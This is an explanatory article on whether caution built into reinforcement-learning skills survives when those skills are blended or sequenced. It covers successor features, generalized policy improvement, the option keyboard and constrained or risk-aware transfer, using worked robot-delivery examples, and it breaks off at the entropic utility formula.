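# Does caution learned in one skill carry over when skills are recombined?

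## What are skills, and what would it mean for their caution to survive recombination?

In artificial intelligence, a skill is a learned or written way of doing something that an agent can store and reuse in other tasks. An agent can combine skills to do things that nobody trained it to do, which is called composition. Many skills also include some caution, meaning a learned tendency to avoid harm, such as holding a hand steady or keeping away from an edge. Researchers in robotics, reinforcement learning and language models have studied, mostly separately, whether this caution still works after composition.

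Suppose a robot has learned to carry full cups across a room without spilling and, separately, to walk fast. Its owner now tells it to walk fast while carrying a cup. How much of its caution survives depends on how it avoided spills. If it took short steps, the new instruction rules that out. If it corrected the tilt of its hand many times a second, it can keep doing so, but it learned those corrections for the small jolts of a slow walk, and a fast walk causes larger ones.

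Engineers have built robots much like this one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Hold My Beer* that the factory controller of a Unitree G1 humanoid makes the robot's hand shake more than ten times as hard as a human's, even when the robot only steps in place. When they trained a single learner to control the whole body, better walking brought more penalties for a shaky hand, and once those penalties dominated, the robot sometimes fell. They therefore gave the arms and legs separate learners with separate rewards, with the arms acting 100 times a second and the legs 50.

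Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyTray*, began with a finished walking skill instead. They had rewarded it for keeping a tray level, but not for what happened to an object on the tray. With this skill alone, the robot succeeded in 47.4% of simulated runs with a loaded tray. When they froze the skill and trained a stabiliser on top of it, the success rate rose to 96.9%. Both groups got their results by training on the combination itself, whereas the robot in the example has trained only on each skill separately.

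### Reward, value and policy

Most of the skills in this field come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, guided by a score. At each step, the agent is in a state $s$ (for a walking robot, the positions and speeds of its joints), takes an action $a$ (a target position for each joint), receives a number called the reward $r$, and arrives in a new state. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state. Designers choose the reward, and the agent searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

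"Over time" needs a definition, because a reward now and a reward much later may not count the same. The usual one is the discounted return,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ that gets a reward of 1 on reaching its goal. If it arrives after 15 steps the reward is worth 0.86 to it at the start, and after 17 steps 0.84. Discounting therefore makes an agent hurry, a little, even when nobody has asked it to.

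The value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \text{then } \pi\,\right]$$

Murphy illustrates it with a column of three squares and an exit at each end, where only the bottom exit gives a reward of 1. Under the best policy and with $\gamma = 0.9$, a move down is worth 1 from the lowest square, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the top. A move up from the middle square is worth only 0.73, because the agent must then come all the way back down. An agent that knows these values can act well without looking ahead, by taking the action with the highest value.

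Likewise, if the reward penalizes a harm such as spilling, a hasty stride has a lower value several steps before any liquid leaves the cup. But that value is correct only for one reward and one policy followed afterwards. The value of a stride under the careful policy is calculated as if the careful policy also takes the next stride. If another skill takes over at that point, the value no longer predicts what will happen.

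### Options and skill libraries

To store and reuse a skill, an agent needs to know which actions to take, where the skill applies and when it is finished. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) supplied the standard definition, called an option, in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option is a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$: a set $I$ of states in which it may start, a policy $\pi$ that it follows while it runs, and a stopping rule $\beta(s)$, the probability that it ends on reaching state $s$. Their option for opening a door has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob. It may start only in states where there is a door, and it stops when the door is open.

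The start set and the stopping rule can themselves provide some protection. Sutton and colleagues describe a robot that docks with its battery charger using a policy written only for states in which the charger is in view. The option stops once the robot has docked. It also stops if the charger drops out of view, because the policy doesn't cover those states. A skill that stops outside the states it was written for is safer to reuse than one that keeps running, provided that whatever runs next can handle the situation.

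A skill library is a store of skills with a way to find or combine them. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, in which "skill" refers to at least six kinds of object, including program code, lessons in plain language, packages of instructions, small add-ons to a model's weights and records of past attempts. The survey leaves out classical options, which are policies inside one environment. It mostly covers agent skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, that a language-model agent loads to do a kind of task.

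### Ways of combining skills

An agent can blend skills so that several of them shape each action. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) uses Richard Sutton's comparison of an ordinary agent to someone who plays a piano one key at a time and would gain a great deal from being able to play chords. One way to blend skills is to mix their policies, but Barreto and colleagues object that this loses the intention behind each skill. For example, if a robot can grasp a mug either by the handle or around the rim, a motion halfway between the two may grasp nothing.

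Skills can be combined by blending their goals. Each skill was trained to accumulate a numerical signal, and the agent adds these signals together with weights. Adding walking and grasping favours doing both at once, while subtracting grasping from walking favours walking without grasping anything. The agent needs no new training for this because it uses successor features, which are stored forecasts of what each skill will encounter. The blended policy can pick an action that none of the original skills would have picked in that state. This makes the method powerful but complicates safety, because even a long record of careful behaviour in each skill contains no instance of the new action in that state.

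Skills can also run one after another. Sutton and colleagues define the sequence $ab$ as following option $a$ until it stops and then option $b$ until it stops, leaving $b$ out if $a$ ends somewhere $b$ may not start. Murphy describes a method called skill chaining that builds such sequences backwards. The agent first learns a skill that reaches the final goal and identifies the states from which it succeeds. It then learns a second skill whose goal is to reach one of those states, and so on back towards the beginning. Each skill therefore aims for the start set of the next, which contains the states from which that next skill tends to reach its goal within a time limit. The start set doesn't take into account whether the skill breaks anything on the way, unless the definition of success does.

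In the loosest arrangement, one agent has many skills and chooses among them. In the options framework, this is a policy over options, where the agent picks a new option whenever one ends, from those that can start in the current state. Language-model agents choose skills in a similar but less orderly way. According to *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026), the agent decides whether and when to use each skill from its written description. Nobody lists the combinations in advance, and with a few hundred skills there would be too many to list.

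### Where caution can sit

The most familiar place for caution is a penalty in the reward. Li and colleagues, for instance, subtract the squared acceleration of the robot's hand. The agent weighs such a penalty against everything else in the reward. With Murphy's figures, arriving after 15 steps instead of 17 gains the agent about 0.017 in discounted reward. Suppose a spill carries a penalty of 1, the delivery still counts, and the discounting of the spill penalty is small enough to ignore. Hurrying then increases the expected reward as long as it raises the chance of a spill by less than 1.7 percentage points. If the same penalty is used in a task where the delivery reward is 10 instead of 1, that threshold rises to 17 percentage points, so the robot will accept ten times as much added risk of a spill even though the penalty hasn't changed.

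A limit on harm works differently. It caps the total cost that a policy may be expected to run up, however much reward is on offer. In a constrained Markov decision process the agent solves

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward, $J_C$ the expected total cost and $d$ the budget. Many algorithms turn the limit back into a price during training: they maximise $J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$ and raise $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, for as long as the cost exceeds the budget. The limit may be the same in two tasks while the right price is not. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, used the same budget of 25 in all their simulated tasks, but set $\lambda$ at roughly 0.06 to 0.15 for steering around hazards and at 20 to 30 for running under a speed limit, because rewards in the running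 tasks are about a hundred times larger. An agent that took its price from the one task to the other would be wildly reckless or nearly paralysed.

Caution may also be a habit in the policy with no stated reason. The robot takes short steps, but nothing in its stored numbers connects short steps with spills. One can always supply a reason afterwards, since Barreto and colleagues show that any policy is the best one for some signal. For example, the signal could give 0 for the action the policy would take and a negative number for every other action. That signal reproduces the habit exactly, but it helps little in a new task because it penalizes a longer, steady stride as severely as a stumble.

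Finally, caution can be built outside the skills, in a safety filter that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces dangerous ones, whichever skill they come from. One version of Huang and colleagues' stabiliser is close to this, because it adds corrections to the walking skill's target joint positions. It is not quite a filter, since the team trained it on top of one particular walking skill and it is not guaranteed to work with another.

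Whether caution survives depends on where it is held and how the skills are combined. In a blend, a penalty competes with the other skill's rewards, so how much of its effect remains depends on the weights. In a sequence, the penalty shapes behaviour only while its own skill is running. A habit also lasts only until the handover in a sequence, but a blend can erase it at the first step by choosing an action that neither skill would have taken. Limits on harm can add up, so two skills that each stay within a limit of 25 can cause 50 in total when one follows the other. A filter is the most likely to survive all three kinds of combination, but it protects only against dangers that its designers anticipated and that it can detect in time.

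### Three questions, and three meanings of "safe"

Whether caution survives recombination is easily confused with three other questions. The first is whether the combined behaviour is safe. The second is whether an agent with caution from an old skill does better in a new task than an agent without it. The third is whether anybody could certify the combination as safe before running it, by inspecting only the parts. These questions can have different answers. A robot with a lid on its cup can walk fast without spilling, but the lid prevents the spill, not the robot's caution. When Huang and colleagues pushed their simulated robot, the best stabiliser raised success from 9.1% to 84.6%, a large improvement that still left about one run in seven a failure. They hope to see such robots carry sterile instruments in operating rooms, where that failure rate would be too high.

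Certification depends on whether people can know beforehand that caution will survive recombination, and some already act as if they can. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* reports that ClawHub, a public platform for agent skills, scans uploaded skills and labels them "Clean" or "Suspicious". Each label describes only one skill, so the labels on ten clean skills provide no information about the combination when an agent loads them together.

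"Safe" itself has at least three meanings in this literature:

- Low expected harm: the average cost over many runs is small.
- Low variance of outcome: runs differ little from one another, so that disasters are rare.
- Never leaving a safe set: the agent stays at all times within a set of permitted states.

An example from Tetteh and Fleming separates the first two. A policy has a cost of 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, yet one run in ten exceeds the budget fourfold. *SteinGate* (2026) criticizes limits on expected cost for the same reason, that many safe runs can offset a rare catastrophe. A second policy with a cost of exactly 10 in every run has the same expected harm and no variance. But if any cost means that the agent has left the safe set, the second policy leaves it in every run, while the first leaves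 it in only a tenth of them.

The gap between average and worst case also appears in experiments. In one simulated navigation task, Tetteh and Fleming found that policies from a standard algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization, had an average cost of 19 against the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of runs averaged 139. Those policies were also nearly useless, earning a reward of 2.9 while less careful ones earned about 25.

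*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the safe set, the states that break no rule at present, from the feasible set, the states from which a given policy will continue to break none. A robot one stride from a wall, with its cup upright, is in the safe set whatever its speed. If it is walking slowly, it can stop, so the state is also feasible. If it is walking fast, it may be unable to stop in time. This distinction matters a good deal for recombined skills because the feasible set changes with the policy. If the robot is given a different way of walking, states that used to be feasible can become states from which it will eventually spill.

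## How does the option keyboard combine skills, and what happens to a penalty for harm?

The option keyboard combines skills by adding up their goals, each multiplied by a weight. If those goals include a penalty for harm, the weights scale it too. They can shrink the penalty until it no longer changes any decision, and a negative weight turns it into a reward. Both results follow from the formulas behind the keyboard.

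An imaginary delivery robot can reach its customer by a bridge or a road. The bridge is shorter, but the robot sometimes falls on it, gets up and carries on. The road is longer but safe. The robot has learned a hasty skill, which earns points for deliveries, and a careful skill, which earns the same points but loses some for every fall. The figures below are calculated for this example and are not experimental results.

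### Successor features

An ordinary value is correct for only one reward because it mixes what will happen with how much it counts. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two apart. They write the reward for each step as a weighted sum of features:

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s,a,s')$$

The features $\phi$ describe what happens in a step, and the weights $w$ are the points for each feature. The robot needs two features. The first is 1 when it completes a delivery, the second is 1 when it falls, and each is 0 otherwise. The hasty skill has weights (1, 0). The careful skill has weights (1, −5), so one fall cancels five deliveries. Any other pair of weights defines a new task in the same surroundings.

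Because the weights are constant, they factor out of the expected return:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k \phi_{t+k} \,\Big|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]^\top w = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

The vector $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ contains the successor features of the policy $\pi$. Each entry is the expected discounted total of one feature if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Successor features obey the same recursion as ordinary values,

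$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\right]$$

so an agent can learn them with standard methods, treating each feature as if it were a reward.

The hasty skill takes the bridge. Suppose its successor features are (1, 0.3) where the two routes part, meaning one delivery and an average of 0.3 falls. The careful skill takes the road and has successor features (0.9, 0). Its delivery value is lower because the parcel arrives later.

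The agent now needs only a dot product to evaluate a stored policy under new weights, a step called generalized policy evaluation (GPE). The bridge is worth 1 − 5 × 0.3 = −0.5 with the careful weights and 1 with the hasty weights, while the road is worth 0.9 with both. *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a commuter whose route has length 4, coffee rated 3 and food rated 5. On a day when distance has a weight of −1.5, coffee 1 and food 0, the route is worth −3. If the commuter is hungry and food has a weight of 1, the same route is worth 2, and the commuter can calculate this without walking it again.

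This helps with safety because the hasty skill's successor features include the 0.3 falls on the bridge, even though the skill was trained without a penalty for falling. The agent can use that figure as soon as a task penalizes falls. The agent therefore keeps its knowledge of a danger in $\psi$ across tasks, while its aversion to that danger is in $w$, which changes with the task.

### Generalized policy improvement

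The agent could use GPE to pick the best stored policy and then follow it to the end. It can often do better by choosing again at every step. The rule for this is generalized policy improvement, or GPI:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a\ \max_i\ Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

For each action, the agent looks up the value of taking it and then following whichever stored policy is best from there. It takes the action with the highest value and repeats the calculation in the next state, where a different stored policy may be best. For instance, the commuter knows a route by café A, a route by café B, and a long route through a park that passes both cafés. When the commuter is hungry, the first route looks best from home. At café A, the commuter compares the routes again and switches to the last part of the long one. The commuter visits both cafés without the detour through the park, despite never having learned this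 combined route.

If the stored values are exact, the new policy is at least as good as every stored policy, in every state and for every first action:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ \ge\ \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

The proof compares two plans. In the first, the agent takes action $a$, uses the GPI rule once in the next state $s'$, and then follows the best stored policy. In the second, it takes $a$ and then follows some stored policy $\pi_i$ throughout. The first plan is at least as good, because the rule picks the best combination of action and stored policy in $s'$, and $\pi_i$ with its own next action is one of the combinations on offer:

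$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_b \max_j Q^{\pi_j}(s',b)\right] \ \ge\ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi_i}(s',\pi_i(s'))\right] = Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

By the same reasoning, using the rule for two steps is at least as good as using it for one, and so on. In the limit, the agent always uses the rule.

Learned values contain errors. If no stored value is off by more than $\epsilon$, Barreto and colleagues show that the guarantee becomes

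$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ \ge\ \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, the possible loss is 40 times the largest error, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 200 times. In the bound, $\epsilon$ must cover every state and action, including those the agent has hardly ever tried. This is a problem for careful skills, which have little experience of the dangers they avoid. A large penalty also magnifies errors. With a weight of −5, an error of 0.1 in the expected number of falls becomes an error of 0.5 in the value. And because the rule selects the action with the highest estimated value, it tends to pick actions whose value is overestimated for some skill. Barreto and colleagues mention this problem, and their algorithm keeps updating whichever successor features determine the choice.

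A second theorem in the same paper compares the new policy with the best possible one for the new weights $w$. If the agent has stored the best policies for the weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it loses at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert + \epsilon\right)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature vector. An agent therefore does well on tasks close to one it has already solved. The bound is loose, however. With $\gamma = 0.95$, exact values and $\phi_{\max} = 1$, a distance of 0.1 between the weights allows a loss of 4, when the robot's whole delivery is worth 1.

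In practice the method did much better than such bounds suggest. Barreto and colleagues tested it in four simulated rooms containing 12 objects from three classes. They ran 250 tasks in a row, each lasting 20,000 steps, and for each task they drew a new random reward between −1 and 1 for each class. The agent's average return was more than twice that of a method that reused old policies without successor features. An object to avoid in one task could be one to collect in the next, so the agent avoided "bad" objects only until the reward weights changed.

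### Keys, chords and the player

The policies in that framework never end, and the weights stay fixed for a whole task. *The Option Keyboard* adds stopping. As the previous section explained, a signal can reproduce any policy by penalizing every other action. To cover the rest of an option, Barreto and colleagues add a fictitious action $\tau$, which means "stop now". They call the resulting signal an extended cumulant, $e(h,a,s')$. It depends on $h$, the history since the option began, as well as on the action and the next state. The value of $e(h,\tau)$ is a bonus for stopping, and the option ends when this bonus is greater than anything it can expect from carrying on:

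$$e(h,\tau) \ >\ \max_{a \ne \tau} Q_e(h,a)$$

If that already holds in the first state, the option cannot start there. A single signal thus defines all three parts of an option: where it starts, what it does and when it stops. Barreto and colleagues prove that every option with a deterministic stopping rule has infinitely many such signals.

Suppose an agent has learned $d$ options, one for each of the cumulants $e_1, \dots, e_d$. These are its keys. For each key $j$, it also stores how much of every other key's cumulant that key would collect, which makes $d^2$ value functions in all. A chord is a vector of weights $w$, and it stands for the combined cumulant $e = \sum_i w_i e_i$. The agent evaluates every key under the chord and then applies GPI, with stopping as one of the possible actions:

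$$Q_e^{j}(h,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_{e_i}^{j}(h,a), \qquad \pi_w(h) \in \arg\max_{a \,\in\, A \cup \{\tau\}}\ \max_j\ Q_e^{j}(h,a)$$

A second learner, the player, chooses the chords. It picks a $w$, the keyboard acts until it selects $\tau$, and the player then receives the reward collected along the way and picks another $w$. The player treats each chord as a single action that can last many steps, and it can be almost any reinforcement learning algorithm.

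The keyboard evaluates each key under every cumulant, which avoids an error that can arise from simply adding up each skill's value for its own goal. Suppose the robot can still turn back after one step towards the bridge, and that the careful skill would do so, with a delivery score of 0.88. If the agent adds the two skills' own values with equal weights, the step towards the bridge scores 1 + 0.88 = 1.88 and the road 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. The first sum includes both the hasty skill's quick delivery and the careful skill's retreat, though the robot can't do both. GPE avoids this by evaluating each policy under every cumulant. With equal weights the combined points are (2, −5), so the step towards the bridge is worth 0.5 if the hasty skill continues and 1.76 if the careful skill turns back. The road is worth 1.8, so the robot takes it. When Barreto and colleagues tried a version of the simpler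 method on a simulated robot, GPE and GPI outperformed it.

### Two experiments

In the first experiment, an agent forages on a 12-by-12 grid and must keep its stocks of two nutrients within certain bounds. Some food contains the first nutrient, some the second, and some both. Each stock shrinks by 0.05 per step. In one scenario, food with the second nutrient earns 5 points per unit while that nutrient's stock is between 5 and 15, and loses 1 point per unit otherwise. Barreto and colleagues trained two keys, one for each nutrient, for 5 million steps, and gave the player eight chords, all the pairs of −1, 0 and 1 except (0, 0). Over ten runs, they compared it with a player with only the two keys and an agent with no options. The player with eight chords did at least as well as both in every scenario, and often clearly better.

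Negative weights can produce caution in this game. In one variant, both nutrients are good at first but bad beyond a certain stock. The player with only two keys did very badly because both keys collect food and it had no way to stop. Adding a single chord with a negative weight improved its results considerably, while adding the chord (1, 1) did not help. The 2020 article by Barreto and colleagues reports a similar result. An agent that had learned only to seek coffee and to seek food could immediately seek coffee while avoiding food, without any training in avoidance. An agent can therefore show caution that none of its skills had, if it tracks the relevant feature and somebody chooses the right sign for the weight.

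In the second experiment, a simulated four-legged robot with eight motors has to reach a target in a square arena. Its only reward is 1 each time it reaches the target, which then moves. The keyboard has three keys, for walking in directions 120 degrees apart. Each key's cumulant is the robot's speed in that key's direction, and each option lasts eight steps. After 10 million steps of training for the keyboard, the player could use chords to walk in directions between the three. Players with more directions to choose from (four, six or eight) learned more slowly but performed better in the end. An agent that controlled the motors directly made little progress because it rarely reached the target by chance.

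Barreto and colleagues also sampled 100,000 chords to check how often the robot used combinations, looking at whether the chosen action came from one of the three keys. Near the trained directions it mostly did, but further away combined actions became essential. Both experiments measured reward, and neither counted accidents or had a cumulant for them.

### Dilution and reversal

To see what a chord does to a penalty, combine the delivery robot's two skills, with the hasty skill at full strength and the careful one at strength $k$. The weights are

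$$(1, 0) + k\,(1, -5) = (1 + k,\ -5k)$$

The bridge is then worth $(1+k) - 0.3 \times 5k = 1 - 0.5k$, and the road is worth $0.9 + 0.9k$. The robot takes the road only if $1.4k > 0.1$, so $k$ must exceed 1/14, or about 0.071. At $k = 0.05$ it takes the bridge, even though the blend includes the careful skill with its full penalty of 5.

| Chord | Weights (delivery, fall) | Value of bridge | Value of road | Route |
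|---|---|---|---|---|
| hasty | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.9 | bridge |
| careful | (1, −5) | −0.5 | 0.9 | road |
| hasty + careful | (2, −5) | 0.5 | 1.8 | road |
| hasty + 0.05 × careful | (1.05, −0.25) | 0.975 | 0.945 | bridge |
| hasty − careful | (0, 5) | 1.5 | 0 | bridge |

The choice depends on the penalty for a fall relative to the reward for a delivery, which is $5k/(1+k)$. Compared with the road, the bridge gains 0.1 of a delivery but adds 0.3 falls, so the road wins only if this relative penalty is more than a third. The careful skill alone has a relative penalty of 5, fifteen times that threshold. Mixing in an equal share of the hasty skill halves the penalty. The road still wins here, but the halving could switch the choice to the bridge if the bridge gained more deliveries per fall. The penalty can also be diluted when every skill is at full strength. If a chord adds one careful skill to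 $n$ others that reward delivery and ignore falls, the weights on deliveries and falls are $(n+1, -5)$, and the bridge wins once $n$ is greater than 14.

Subtraction is worse because it can turn the penalty for falls into a reward. The robot's operator might play "hasty minus careful" to get a less cautious delivery. The points for delivery cancel out, leaving only a reward of 5 for each fall. The robot then seeks falls, whereas a person we call "not careful" is only indifferent to them. Subtracting less doesn't solve the problem. The chord "hasty minus a tenth of careful" has the weights (0.9, 0.5), so the robot still makes its deliveries but also earns half a point whenever it falls.

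A chord can reverse or weaken the stopping rule in the same way, because the bonus for stopping is part of the cumulant. In the foraging game, each key loses a point for every step it continues after a meal, which makes it stop. A chord of (−1, −1) reverses both signs, so by the formulas, continuing after a meal earns 2 points a step and stopping earns nothing. Now suppose a careful skill loses 1 point by continuing when the agent can no longer see where it is going, while a hasty skill has an expected gain of 0.2 points from continuing. If stopping earns nothing, the blend stops only when the careful skill's strength is above 0.2.

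The player can learn to avoid such chords if its own reward includes the penalty for falls, though it has to try some bad chords first. If its reward counts only deliveries, it has an incentive to choose them, because it earns 1 by the bridge and 0.9 by the road. It then learns to keep $k$ below 1/14, and the careful skill's training does not prevent this.

A designer could use the same arithmetic to carry the caution over intact. "Careful minus hasty" has the weights (0, −5), which is the penalty alone. The designer could add it to every chord and let the player change only the other weights. A fall would then cancel out five deliveries when delivery has a weight of 1. But if the player raised that weight to 20, a fall would cancel out only a quarter of a delivery, and the robot would take the bridge again. The designer would therefore have to cap the other weights as well.

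### What the guarantee covers

The GPI guarantee concerns the combined cumulant and nothing else. It does put some limit on harm, but the limit depends on the chord. Let $D$ and $F$ be the expected deliveries and falls of the combined policy, $D_i$ and $F_i$ those of a stored one, and $p$ the price of a fall. The guarantee says that $D - pF \ge D_i - pF_i$, and therefore

$$F \ \le\ F_i + \frac{D - D_i}{p}$$

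The combined policy may cause more falls than a stored one, but only if its extra deliveries offset the penalty for them. The road, for example, has $F_i = 0$ and $D_i = 0.9$. If no policy can score more than 1 on delivery, the combined policy can beat the road by at most 0.1, so with a penalty of 5 per fall it has at most 0.02 falls. For the chord with $k = 0.05$, the penalty is about 0.24 per fall and the limit rises to 0.42, which is high enough to allow the bridge. For "hasty minus careful", the guarantee sets a minimum on falls instead of a maximum. The combined policy must collect at least as much of the signal as the bridge does, so it has at least 0.3 falls.

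A careful habit has even less protection than a penalty, because GPI compares forecasts and gives no special weight to the action a skill would normally take. Suppose an agent on a grid has one skill for seeking coffee and another for seeking food. The coffee is two squares to its right, and the food is on the square between. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the task end when the agent gets the coffee. Both skills move the agent right, the first because that is the quickest way to the coffee and the second because the food is there.

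With the chord "coffee minus food", a step to the right is worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, because it brings food at once and coffee one step later. A step up is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, because the agent can then pass above the food and reach the coffee on the fourth step. The agent therefore steps up, which neither skill would have done. The chord was meant to produce this kind of new behaviour, but it is dangerous if the square above is the edge of a staircase. Both skills had always avoided that square only because it was never on their way, so an inspector who watched them separately would have seen no risk.

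### Harms that no feature records

Neither of the agent's features represents stairs, so no chord can make it avoid them for their own sake. More generally, two policies with the same successor features have equal values under every choice of weights, so the agent has no basis for preferring one. Suppose the delivery robot can stay on the pavement or cut a corner through a flower bed. Both routes have 0 falls, but the short cut scores 0.91 on delivery instead of 0.9. Every chord that gives delivery a positive weight then sends the robot through the flowers, even if the penalty for falls is raised to 5,000.

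Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, separate this problem from the other sources of error. They extend the second theorem above to rewards that the features can only approximate. Their bound on the loss has three terms: the distance to the nearest task already solved, the error in the learned successor features, and the gap between the true reward and the nearest weighted sum of features,

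$$\lVert r - \phi^\top w_r \rVert$$

More skills reduce the first term and better training reduces the second. Neither affects the third, which disappears only if the features can express the reward exactly. If the true reward includes a penalty for crushed flowers and no feature reflects them, the gap stays as large as the part of that penalty the features can't express.

The four-legged robot in *The Option Keyboard* is a real example of this problem. All its cumulants measure speed, so a fall or a collision affects its choices only by slowing it down. Barreto and colleagues point out that one of the features may be the reward itself, which in principle is a simple solution, but only if somebody knows about the harm before training starts. Di Ventura and colleagues call the need to choose features in advance "the curse of $\phi$". They describe forward-backward representations, which forecast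 the states an agent will visit instead of a chosen list of features. In theory these can express any reward, including a penalty that somebody thinks of later, but in practice they have to compress the forecasts and can lose details.

### Later keyboards

In *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard*, Carvalho, Saraiva and colleagues (2023) let the agent discover its own features. It learns features and weights together, fitting both to the rewards of its training tasks. They trained it on 32 tasks in a simulated 3D playroom, such as finding an object or placing one object near another, and then tested it on combinations of these tasks. On the longer combinations, it matched the alternatives' performance with at least 100 million fewer steps of experience. No method did well when the agent had to place four objects in one task.

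The player gives each known task a weight of either 0 or 1, so it never subtracts a skill and cannot reverse a penalty. It can still dilute one, since 32 tasks are more than enough to reach the 14-to-1 ratio in the robot example. The discovered features are a greater concern, because every training task gave a reward of 1 for completion and no penalty for damage on the way. Features that match these rewards need not record whether the agent knocked anything over.

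*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose the keys. With GPI alone, an agent may need to store an optimal policy for every possible weighting of the features, and the number of these policies often grows exponentially with the number of features. Alegre and colleagues start with one key and train a player that can change the chord in every state. They then look for tasks where some action would be better than anything the player can produce, learn a new key for one of them, and repeat. They prove that, if training is exact, the procedure ends with a set of keys that is no larger than the full set of policies and solves every task with non-negative weights. In a simulated mining task, two or three keys were enough for nearly optimal results.

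Alegre and colleagues construct a small example in which no chord can select the best action, whatever the keys. The same can happen to the delivery robot if it gains a footpath with successor features (0.92, 0.1), a compromise between the road and the bridge in both speed and danger. The footpath beats the road only if the penalty per fall is below 0.2 deliveries, and it beats the bridge only if the penalty is above 0.4. No penalty meets both conditions, so as the penalty is lowered, the robot switches straight from the road, with no expected falls, to the bridge, with 0.3. A cap of 0.1 on expected falls would select the footpath, because it rules out the bridge and the footpath is faster than the road.

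One of Alegre and colleagues' tests has a real penalty for harm. A simulated car on a motorway has three features, for speed, driving in the right-hand lane and changing lanes, and a crash takes 10 points off each. Each task gives the features weights that are never negative and add up to 1, so a crash lowers the reward by exactly 10 points in every task, and the penalty can't be diluted. Leaving the road has no such fixed penalty. It sets all three features to zero, so a car loses nothing by leaving the road in a task that only penalizes lane changes.

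The protection doesn't extend to the chords either. Alegre and colleagues require a chord's weight vector to have length 1 but allow negative weights, so a crash within a chord can do anything from subtracting about 17 points to adding about 17. A chord that weights speed at 0.71 and the right-hand lane at −0.71 gives crashes no weight. The player's own training should keep it from using such chords at the wrong moment, because the task's reward still includes the full 10-point penalty for a crash. The system's caution therefore depends on the player at least as much as on the keys.

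The motorway test could have measured this, but Alegre and colleagues report returns, in which fast driving can offset a few crashes, and give no crash counts. Carvalho and colleagues' main results are also success rates and returns. A direct test would train the keys with a penalty, play a wide range of chords, including negative ones, and count the accidents under each.

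## Do risk aversion and limits on harm transfer through successor features?

A penalty for harm depends on the reward weights, so a new combination of skills can shrink or reverse it. Researchers have tried two other forms of caution: risk aversion, in which the agent gives up some expected reward for a more predictable outcome, and limits on harm. Both can carry over to new tasks through successor features, but in addition to careful skills, risk aversion requires the agent to work out how risky each stored skill is under the new rewards, and a limit on harm requires it to work out how large a penalty will keep it within the limit.

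### Careful skills, careless comparison

In *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021) demonstrate the problem on a five-by-five grid. The agent must reach a goal worth 20 points. It loses 1 point per step, and one time in five it moves at random. Some squares contain traps, of type X or Y, that end the episode. In the first training task, both types carry a 20-point penalty, and in the second, neither does. In the new task, only X carries the penalty.

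The agent has one policy for each training task, and each is optimal for a risk-averse agent in that task. The first policy takes a safe route and the second a hazardous one. In the new task, only the X traps carry a large penalty, so the best route lies between those two. Gimelfarb and colleagues combined the policies with generalized policy improvement (GPI), which picks the action with the highest forecast over all stored policies. When the forecasts accounted for risk, the agent found the best risk-averse route by joining parts of the two old ones. When the forecasts were expected returns, it did not find that route, even though both of its policies were risk-averse.

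As with a careful habit, GPI takes a risk-averse policy's actions only if they have the highest forecast return. Suppose a safe route always earns 10 points, while a risky route earns 15 points 90% of the time and loses 20 points the other 10%, for an expected return of 11.5. If one stored policy would take the risky route, ordinary GPI takes it too, even if another stored policy would take the safe one.

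### A score that includes risk

Gimelfarb and colleagues replace the expected return with the entropic utility:

$$U_\beta[R] = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

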